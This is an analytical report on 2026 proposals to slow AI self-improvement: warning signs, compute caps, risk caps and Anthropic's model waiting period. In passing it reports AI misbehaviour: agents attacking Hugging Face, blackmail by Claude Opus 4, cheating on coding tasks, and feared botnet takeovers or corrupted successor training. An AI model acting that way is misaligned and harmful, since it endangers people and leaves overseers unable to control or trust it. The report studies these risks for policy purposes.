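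Davidson differs mainly in wanting companies to stop before they reach that point. Davidson proposes that a company pause at either of two warning signs unless it already has strong protective measures. The first is three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, if AI is plausibly the cause. Davidson uses such a long period so that a lucky streak doesn't trigger a pause. The second is one year's worth of progress in six months, if AI is very likely the cause. Davidson also wants a company that sees the faster pace but doesn't know the cause to pause while it finds out, which Anthropic's policy doesn't require.

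The sign appears later when progress is measured over a longer period. Suppose software progress jumps to three times its normal speed. The 18-month measure would take nine months to reach the limit, and in that time the company would have made as much progress as it used to make in 27 months. The six-month measure would reach the limit in three months.

Davidson's second sign, meant for such sudden jumps, is that AI can do so many research tasks unaided that the company cannot rule out a threefold speed-up soon. For example, a company might set ten tasks and argue that a model unable to do five of them could not speed up research much. This test is easier to design than one that measures the speed-up, because it only has to rule out a large speed-up. If a model passes but the company doubts that it would speed up research much, a few employees could use it in a randomised trial while development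 stays paused. If the trial is reassuring, the company could resume development and review the decision every month for six months.

### Whether the warning signs have appeared

The second sign arguably appeared in April 2026, when Anthropic's research tasks became too easy to rule out a large speed-up from Claude Mythos Preview. Davidson proposes responding with harder tests, but METR now finds the relevant abilities harder to measure.

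The evidence for the first sign comes from METR's autumn review of Anthropic, which estimated that progress on clearly defined tasks was about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

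Those figures describe overall progress, while Davidson's warning sign concerns software progress. With the equal weights in Anthropic's example, the speed of software progress is twice the overall speed, minus one. METR's central estimate of 1.9 therefore implies that software is progressing 2.8 times as fast as before, just below his danger threshold. An overall figure of 1.4 implies software progress 1.8 times as fast, just below his warning sign.

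The baselines also differ. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR compared the recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Davidson would use 2020–23. Epoch AI's index rose more slowly before reasoning models arrived, so Davidson's earlier baseline would probably make the acceleration look larger. This does not prove that the first sign has appeared, but Davidson asked for a temporary pause on evidence short of proof.

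### A speed limit that the company states itself

Davidson would let a company continue past the warning signs if it had security that could stop both a hostile state and the company's own models, and controls that could prevent a misaligned model from secretly corrupting the training of its successors. An outside body would also have to approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly.

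He gives somewhat lower priority to his most original idea, that a company should work out how fast it can safely improve its models with its current procedures, publish that limit and promise not to exceed it. Faster progress requires more frequent testing and quicker outside approval. It also leaves staff less time to discover what a new model can do, and whistleblowers less time to speak up if the company breaks its rules. A published limit would reassure rivals that they didn't need to rush.

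This applies the argument from response time to a single company, which knows better than anyone how long its own checks take. But Davidson gives no figure, and his exceptions are generous. A company could break the limit to avoid falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, or could write a new policy with a higher limit. Campos's 2023 objection that every company thinks it is more responsible than its rivals applies here too. The limit would still inform outsiders, who could compare the time a company said it needed with how often it trained new models.

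### The Automated Coder as a starting point

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) is addressed to the American government. The team was confident that aggressive pacing should begin at roughly the Automated Coder milestone. Members' median estimates for when that milestone would arrive ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some members thought starting aggressive pacing immediately would clearly be good, while others thought the effect would be neutral or slightly positive. All wanted an immediate trial of moderate pacing.

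One argument for waiting is that an early slowdown mostly delays the Automated Coder and does less to lengthen the period after it, when the team expects much of the danger. Another is that the United States might use up its lead over China too soon. The team estimates that lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods.

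The main argument for starting early is that a later slowdown might not happen. The government might change its mind, or AI might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed that the Automated Coder had arrived. Starting early would also set a precedent and give officials practice. It might even preserve the American lead over China, if American companies used the time to stop China from stealing their models.

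Another problem is that nobody can observe the milestone directly, because it describes a choice between programmers and AI that no company has to make. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) estimated it from METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but that spring he cut the requirement to one year because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. At the four-month doubling time he assumed, that change alone brings the milestone about six months closer. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) conceded that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponded to the milestone. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, which is also hard to measure.

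The plan to wait was soon out of date. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's report on Anthropic implied that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%. They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. On 1 December, Lifland (2026) called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

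Forecasts this unstable are a poor basis for deciding when to prepare. Readers who commented on the AI Futures Project's August post pointed out that no existing statute mentions limits on how companies use their computing power. One estimated that a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency bills within days. Even if Congress can act that quickly, someone has to draft the bill in advance.

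### Limits on computing power and research models

The AI Futures Project suggested four responses. It would introduce them mostly in order of difficulty, and would choose between the second and the third.

| Response | Suggested figure | What auditors would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | All computing power goes to serving customers | Whether the company runs anything else |
| Floors on computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company divides its chips, and whether it publishes its results |
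| Age limit on models that do AI research | About nine months since the end of training | Which tasks count as AI research |
| Cap on risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | How dangerous the company's whole operation is |

The floors would leave 5% of a company's computing power for making models more capable. The team would require companies to publish their safety research because regulators can't reliably distinguish it from capabilities research. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would then pay for the work and have to share the results with its competitors. But companies that had to publish all their safety research might keep their best methods out of the experiments, making them less useful. The team would therefore start with a floor of about 5% and raise it once the rules were working. Companies would also have to agree not to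 train on customers' data or buy data generated by outside AI, because either would turn serving customers into a form of research.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) offered a simpler version in November. Companies would publish audited accounts of how they use their computing power and use no more than 15% of it for capabilities research, compared with 64% at the paper's illustrative company. Any work with some benefit to capabilities would count towards the 15%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI by a year.

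However, a cap on the share of computing power does not limit the amount. If a company's total computing power tripled every year, 15% of it would equal 64% of the original total after about 16 months. This kind of cap therefore works only temporarily unless it is tightened every year. A cap on the absolute amount would not need this tightening.

Unlike the other responses, the age limit needs no trigger. At the current pace on Epoch AI's index, a nine-month-old model is about 10 points behind the newest one. If the pace doubled, it would be 21 points behind. The limit therefore becomes stricter as progress speeds up, and someone who expects no acceleration would expect to give up less by accepting it. Readers of the August post doubted that anyone could define when training ends. They also feared that companies would accumulate more capable models without learning how those models behaved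 in real work.

### A cap of 1% a month

Ideally, the project wanted a government to limit risk directly, if it could manage to. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would cause an existential catastrophe. The government would set a maximum for that chance, and companies could choose how to stay below it.

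The example of 1% a month comes from three assumptions. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task. That period carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which the safety regime could reduce to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. There are three frontier companies, so 18 months contain 54 company-months. If each carries the same risk r, the chance of avoiding a takeover is (1 − r)^54, which must equal 0.6:

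r = 1 − 0.6^(1/54) ≈ 0.94%

The rounded figure is right, but the calculation combines the 40% risk under the safety regime with the 18 months that development would take at full speed. Development under the regime would take longer. The project estimates that domestic pacing could add about a year. Over 30 months, the same total risk would allow each company only 0.57% a month.

| Total risk accepted | Monthly cap per company over 18 months | Monthly cap per company over 30 months |
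|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 0.94% | 0.57% |
| 10% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 0.019% | 0.011% |

The project offers these inputs as examples, not measurements, and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of this period and the difficulty of alignment. The 40% is the team's estimate of what the United States could achieve alone, not a risk anyone ought to accept. For comparison, the American aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A risk of 0.94% a month is about 1 in 77,000 per hour, or 13,000 times as high.

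Capping each company's risk also does not limit the total risk. If six companies instead of three each ran a risk of 0.94% a month for 18 months, the total would be 64% instead of 40%. To hold the total steady, a government would have to lower every company's cap whenever a new competitor appeared.

The project argues that this approach would slow companies when slowing matters most. Fixed floors on computing power gain most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak, but the team would prefer to gain it later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research. A risk cap also gives companies a reason to adopt safer but less efficient methods, or to withdraw a model that misbehaves. These are real advantages if assessors can tell a monthly risk of 0.5% from one of 2%. Nobody has shown that they can, and the project notes that METR's industry-wide risk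 report contained no numerical estimates.

### The later case against waiting for safety cases

Alek Westover argued on the project's own blog in November that companies should not rely on such judgements yet. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) considers a regime in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if it cannot.

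Westover's first objection is that deployment isn't the only danger, since spies could steal a company's methods even if it never released the resulting model. Other countries also have less reason to trust a company that promises to stop later than one that slows down now, and stopping late may leave too little time to negotiate. This objection is weaker against the August proposal, which would assess a company's whole operation, although the team admitted that such assessments might miss some effects on competitors.

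The second objection, which applies to both versions, is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve, and Westover expects dangerous work to continue with official approval. Regulators could also favour some companies over others.

OpenAI's September pause shows that a safety case can lead a company to stop work when one of its assumptions visibly fails. Westover worries that a model could be dangerous even if its safety case has no visible fault. For now, he would restrict research directly, for instance by barring models less than six months old from AI research or by limiting spending on research computing to 10% of its level at the end of 2026. He thinks the year's security incidents already show that full speed is unsafe. Such limits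 are more cautious than waiting for the Automated Coder, and easier to check. But they are harder for sceptics to accept because they would hold back research immediately.

### Whether thresholds allow a compromise

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress hope to win over some of those sceptics. They think concrete thresholds could produce a compromise, because the disagreement about pacing is partly about forecasts. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, also attributes much of the debate over AI policy to disagreement about how quickly AI will advance.

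Even a trigger that a sceptic thinks will probably never go off has an expected cost:

(chance of a true alarm + chance of a false alarm) × cost of slowing down + cost of monitoring

Suppose a sceptic sees a 2% chance that AI will cross the threshold and a 10% chance that someone will wrongly announce that it has. False alarms then account for five-sixths of the expected harm from slowing down, so the sceptic has good reason to care more about the quality of the measurement than about the threshold. The wide range of Anthropic's slope ratios in the spring shows that the fear of false alarms is reasonable.

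Fist and Khan would respond to an alarm by moving people and chips to other uses, such as applying AI in medicine or fixing software vulnerabilities, so that less is lost. That should make agreement easier, provided the chips leave frontier research. In August, OpenAI moved most of the computing power it took from Astra to its other models.

The argument fails where people disagree about more than forecasts. Given clear evidence of a smallpox risk, Narayanan would first choose tighter control of materials, so agreeing on the evidence would not settle how to respond. People who want to slow down also disagree about how slow to go. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed the 2026 letter calling for tools to pace AI, is quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describing a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Lifland wants research to stop now. If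 they had to set a threshold, they would discover how little they agree on, which would be useful but wouldn't be a compromise.

Another difficulty is that a promise is easy to make while its trigger looks remote and harder to keep as the trigger gets closer. Anthropic, for example, dropped its rule on pausing as the relevant threshold drew near. A sceptic who signs expecting nothing to happen has the same reason to withdraw once something does. The compromise is therefore much more dependable in a law, or in a contract with penalties, than in a policy its author can rewrite. It may be most useful for winning early agreement on monitoring and on which response would follow, since sceptics can accept both without changing their forecasts.

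### Red lines on self-improvement

The broadest agreements do not specify numbers. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, called for a ban on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warned that AI might be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. The UK Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will seek an international agreement on human control of AI when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

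*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports that researchers, governments and the leading companies have all acknowledged risks from AI that does AI research by itself. A limit with no number is easier for such different groups to support, and it doesn't go out of date when a benchmark does.

These red lines concern who is in charge, not how fast AI progresses. A company could make progress five times as fast as before without crossing either line, as long as a person approved every training run. That approval might mean little if the person no longer understood what the AI had proposed. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei objects to treating self-improvement as either present or absent. Companies have used models for years to make their chips' calculations more efficient, and a model that builds its successor unaided is at the far end of the same range.

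Governments would have to pick a point in that range to use such a red line as a trigger. They could limit the share of research that AI leads, which Anthropic put at 26% in August, or require that named people be able to explain each major change to a new model. Burnham wants the international agreement to include independent checks, and inspectors would need a rule of this kind to carry them out.

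## Anthropic's waiting period and the call to pace development

On 28 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI shut down part of its training, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support work with other countries on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. This was the only request in their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means moderating the speed of development without stopping it.

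The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Willison later put the number at 1,324. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, and Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

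The 2026 signatories feared that automated research could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so they wanted the tools for slowing down together to exist before anyone needed them. But they didn't say what speed, capability or incident would justify using those tools. The 2023 signatories had likewise asked for a pause without saying what should end it.

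That omission made the letter easier to sign, but it also left "pacing" open to almost any reading. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, wrote in November that "no one knows what that means". Leicht would go faster when security and resilience are comfortable and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. This condition depends on the rate of progress, but Leicht doesn't give a number for it. Leicht expects policymakers to try pacing soon, and to choose a flawed method if nobody has developed a better one. Schulman, in a comment published with the letter, wanted companies to start designing such methods before the government got involved.

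### Two observations that changed Amodei's mind

On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. The attack did little damage, but Amodei thought that more capable agents with the same degree of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

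Neither observation was a threshold that Anthropic had set in advance. The first resembles the company's threshold of doubled progress, but Amodei gave no figure, and Anthropic did not announce that it had met the threshold until November. The public measurements available in September didn't support him, because neither Anthropic's trend line nor Epoch AI's index showed a lasting acceleration that year. METR's October assessment of Anthropic did support him, so he was probably right, but readers in September had to take his word for it.

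The second observation was an event at a rival company, and Anthropic had never promised to slow down in response to such an event. Amodei now thinks every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. That would make a good event trigger if companies adopted it before the next incident, because a serious failure at one company is often evidence about other companies' models.

His botnet forecast could also become a trigger. A company could test whether its agents can take control of a large simulated network, and agree to slow down if they succeed. The forecast includes a deadline for better safeguards, between March and September 2027, but no observation that would show the danger had come early.

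Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", and those countries would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei hoped slowing down would give researchers "an extra year or two" to work on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability, but he didn't yet say how fast development should go.

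### The November proposal

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) put numbers on the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a possible American law for frontier AI. The law would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which would work as follows.

1. A company finishes training a new frontier model.
2. If the model has "significantly greater capabilities", a waiting period begins.
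3. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, the company may not use the model to make future frontier models more capable.
4. A qualified government agency may make the waiting period substantially longer.

The outline has four other parts. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Finally, the government could block the training or use of a model that had reached a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. This last part resembles the if-then commitments of 2023, except that the government would enforce it. In February, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause under such a condition, but Amodei wants the law to impose this kind of condition on every frontier company.

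Anthropic is trying a shorter waiting period by itself. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. It can use the model for safety and security work immediately, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Parekh also reports that Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the waiting period could lengthen. An evaluation by METR takes at least one to two weeks, so the current wait allows about one evaluation and little time to fix any problems it finds.

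Separately, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. No incident prompted the delay. It began in the same month that Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold of doubled progress, but Amodei gave the higher standard as the reason, not the pace of progress.

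Anthropic has also said how it is using the waiting period. Parekh reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. It has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse.

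A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether outsiders could tell a real delay from a gap that would have occurred anyway. Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its chips for the later stages of their training. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay after such a public statement. The evaluators inside Anthropic could answer the question more reliably than either commenter if the company let them publish how it used its chips from November to January.

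### How a standing limit differs from a trigger

A company that relies on a rate trigger does not slow down until someone shows that progress has accelerated. The waiting period applies from the start, so nobody has to choose a baseline or prove that AI caused an acceleration. It also slows a company more as the time between models gets shorter.

Suppose a company needs C days of research with its newest model to produce the next one, and its research stops completely during a waiting period of W days. Each cycle then takes C + W days, so progress runs at C / (C + W) of its former speed.

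| Waiting period | Slowdown with a six-month cycle | Slowdown with a two-month cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7% | 19% |
| 60 days | 25% | 50% |
| 90 days | 33% | 60% |

If automation cut the cycle from six months to two, a 60-day wait would slow the company by half instead of a quarter, without any new decision. A company with a rate trigger would first have to confirm that progress had sped up. On Epoch AI's index, a threefold acceleration takes about six weeks to exceed the margin of error in a single model's score, and the company would then have to work out the cause.

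The real slowdown would be smaller than the table shows, because research would continue during the wait, with staff still having ideas and using the company's previous model. But the wait would still limit the feedback loop to about six cycles a year, even if AI did research instantaneously, because a model can't help build a better one until 60 days after its own training ends. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

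Unlike a trigger, this kind of limit slows development even when progress is ordinary and the new model is harmless, which amounts to a small false alarm with every model. It also doesn't limit how large a single leap can be, or how much progress comes from buying more chips. The waiting period ends on schedule even if testers are still worried, unless the agency extends it or the government uses its separate power to block the model.

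Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the waiting period but would also bar a company from using a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Far more people could then look for faults before the model shaped the next one, and companies could not keep their best systems to themselves. But releasing a model also exposes the public to its misuse, which is why Anthropic has stopped general releases for now. Under Patel's rule, Anthropic could not use its unreleased models for capabilities research at all. That might well please anyone who wants a longer delay, but it would also give companies a reason to release models before they had adequate safeguards.

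### The threshold that remains

The waiting period still needs a threshold, because someone has to decide which models have "significantly greater capabilities". A 2% improvement presumably doesn't count and a new generation presumably does, but much of AI development falls between the two. Anthropic's own trial instead covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", which could mean the best model Anthropic has trained or the best in the world.

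The choice of baseline model matters as much as the size of the improvement. Suppose the law covered any model that gained at least five points on some index, and a company trained a series of models that each gained three. If the law compared each model with the one just before it, none would have to wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), an earlier proposal, closes this loophole by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. The second model in the series would be six points ahead of that baseline, so the rule would cover it.

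Other details of annawang's proposal would make a waiting period easier to enforce. The wait would start on the date the developer sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. This avoids an argument over when training ended. The wait would cover all internal use except safety testing, so nobody would have to separate capabilities research from other work. Harmless models below a minimum level of capability would be exempt, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named model early to deal with a specific incident.

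Small improvements are still hard to measure. At the current pace, scores on Epoch AI's index rise about seven points in six months and a little over two in two months, but a single model's score is uncertain by about three points either way. If a company trained models more often without making faster progress overall, each improvement would be smaller and the rule might not apply. If progress actually became three times as fast, scores would still rise about seven points every two months, so the rule should apply in the case it is meant for. It could miss a gradual acceleration in which the company updates one model almost continuously, unless the law counts the small improvements together, as annawang suggests.

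According to Parekh, Amodei credits OpenAI with a new measure of capability, perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. A law could use such a measure to define "significantly greater." But a dangerous ability can appear abruptly while perplexity changes smoothly, so lawmakers would probably also want some direct tests for dangerous abilities.

A mistake about this threshold does much less harm than wrongly concluding that progress has doubled and calling a full stop. If the agency wrongly covers a model, the company has to use its previous model for capabilities research for another two or three months. The agency can therefore set a low threshold and accept some unnecessary waits.

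### How much time the measures would buy

The day after Amodei proposed the waiting period, Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated its effect on two milestones. The Superhuman AI Researcher would fully automate AI research, and the Top-Expert-Dominating AI could automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland assumed, generously, that the legal wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. A day later, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence. The first two columns below give Lifland's results, and the last gives Gould and Bostock's.

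| Waiting period | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges, and those for the 14-day wait assume Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period of fastest progress. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are so short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

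The two teams' results agree closely, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate. Any mistake in the model affects both, so they aren't independent evidence.

Those assumptions are hard to check. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers by estimating how long the speed-up minus one takes to double. On this method, going from a 1.5-fold speed-up to a twofold one takes as long as going from twofold to threefold. If AI's usefulness grows more steeply than that, a model held back for 60 days would be further ahead of its predecessor, and holding it back would lose more research time. The team has also had to revise its forecasts sharply since August.

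Gould and Bostock point out that, even with a large allowance for error, the proposal falls well short of Amodei's goal of an extra year or two. Their two results imply that each extra day of waiting delays superintelligence by about 1.9 days. If that rate held for longer waits, delaying superintelligence by one year would require a waiting period of about six months, and delaying it by two years would require about a year. Amodei's outline would allow the agency to extend the wait that far. The nine-month age limit that the AI Futures Project suggested in August falls between these two waiting periods.

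The pretraining delay has an even smaller effect in the model. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic has not stopped its research, so when pretraining begins in January, the company can use whatever its staff and models have learned since November. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could put Anthropic at a large disadvantage against OpenAI and still give the rest of the world almost no extra time. It might still be worthwhile for Anthropic's stated reason, which was to improve the new model's security and alignment before training it.

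### The case for stopping instead

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, found the 14-day wait so inadequate that it almost left him speechless. Responding to the September essay, he had compared AI development to driving through thick fog at 90 km/h, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei seemed to want to slow to about 50 km/h, when the only safe course was to stop the car. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) corrected that figure to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

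He supported this with a calculation that assumes it takes six more generations of Claude to reach a model Anthropic can no longer stop, and that no progress happens during each 14-day wait. The waits then add up to 6 × 14 = 84 days. He meant this as an optimistic estimate, and Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is less than half of it. His corrected speed also fits the earlier table. Slowing from 90 km/h to 85 km/h is a reduction of about 6%, and a 14-day wait slows a six-month cycle by at most 7%. With a two-month cycle, a 14-day wait would slow the car to 73 km/h, and a 60-day wait would slow it to 45 km/h.

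If AI developers get clear warnings some months before a catastrophe, the extra weeks gained by slowing down could let them act in time, but without such warnings, slowing down only postpones the catastrophe. Amodei thinks researchers can anticipate dangers much further ahead than they could in 2023, because they have learned so much from current models about what can go wrong. Häggström doubts that this is enough to justify continuing, and objects that Amodei won't adopt even the longer waiting period unless OpenAI and other competitors do the same. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally.

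Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes the reasoning behind the proposal in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei believes that people can make the risks of AI "very small" with the right choices, but Mowshowitz says Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that good engineering and moderate caution solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doesn't expect them to be enough for superintelligence. Amodei also defends staying at the front of the field because a leading company can pull its competitors towards better safety practices. He admits that staying there also speeds up the field, and that a company that isn't in the lead can still have some of this influence. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is encouraging others to race towards superintelligence in return for safety standards that are still far too low.

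Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping altogether: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are very great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. He also considers a halt infeasible, and puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States can stay ahead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would first pause AI research, partly to show China that the offer was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused to slow down, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing the lead. Amodei says little about international agreement in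 the November essay, although it was the third of his steps in September.

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argued that if Anthropic thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic at the front, and a 60% chance with only its competitors there, then stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome. This assumes that a lone stop changes nothing else, but campaigners for a unilateral stop expect it to raise public awareness and make a general slowdown more likely. Suppose a general slowdown would go well 95% of the time. A lone stop would then be the better choice if it had more than a 57% chance of bringing one about, since 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.57 is about 0.8. Hardly anyone could defend a figure that high today, but none of the inputs is a measurement, and if the chance of success with Anthropic at the front were 65% instead of 80%, the threshold would be only about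 14%.

### OpenAI's response and the prospects for a law

OpenAI supports pacing in general. The day after the July letter appeared, Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, Axios reports. Parekh reports that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed with Amodei within hours of his September essay, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, also reports that the heads of some of the largest AI companies joined the call.

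Those who agree on the principle have not agreed on a rule. Parekh believes Amodei is the first head of a frontier company to propose a government speed limit on self-improvement. OpenAI's November essay proposed limits on capability instead of speed. A company could obey a waiting period and still exceed a capability limit, or develop AI very quickly while staying below it, so the two proposals would need separate rules.

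Amodei calls his text an early outline. No American law yet requires a company to wait before it uses a new model for research, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September, contains only voluntary commitments. Reuters (December 2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. If a company adopted a waiting period, those auditors could check whether it complied.

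The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) judged strong AI legislation much more likely as a result, but any bill would still need Trump's signature. Parekh recalls that Washington called the September plan a hoax.

States could also act on their own. Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. California, for example, could then require a longer waiting period than Congress does. Amodei also doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

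## The dispute over whether such thresholds can be tested and whose interests they serve

Sceptics of calls for a slowdown say that the fears behind them are unfalsifiable, meaning no observation could show them to be wrong, and that the companies asking for limits are protecting their own business interests. Both complaints became more prominent in 2025 and 2026, and both are partly right.

"Unfalsifiable" can mean three things here. People who predict a catastrophe may never say what they expect to happen first. A threshold may be too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has crossed it. Or whoever set the threshold may move it once a model reaches it. A company can have one of these faults without the others, for instance by setting an exact threshold because of a vague fear.

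### Whether the prediction of catastrophe can fail

The most direct attack is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky and Soares believe that current training methods give AI systems alien preferences, and that once these systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues object that this theory makes "no testable predictions about earlier systems", though they don't ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof.

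Yudkowsky and Soares list some evidence, including Claude Opus 4 using blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks and the chatbot Grok praising Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all distinctly human. Friendly behaviour doesn't count against the theory either, because Yudkowsky and Soares think a model trained to seem friendly will seem friendly whatever it wants. Barnett and colleagues say that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

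A point-by-point reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, suggests that a model is unlikely to attempt a takeover unless it knows it could succeed. This would explain why nobody has caught today's chatbots plotting to kill everyone, but it also means that their good behaviour can't settle the argument. Another possible reply is that a prediction can be tested against one rival view but not another. People who warned long ago about general-purpose AI that acts by itself could have been proved wrong if only narrow tools had been developed, as others expected. When they argue with someone who also expects very powerful AI but thinks it will be friendly, both sides have much less evidence to point to.

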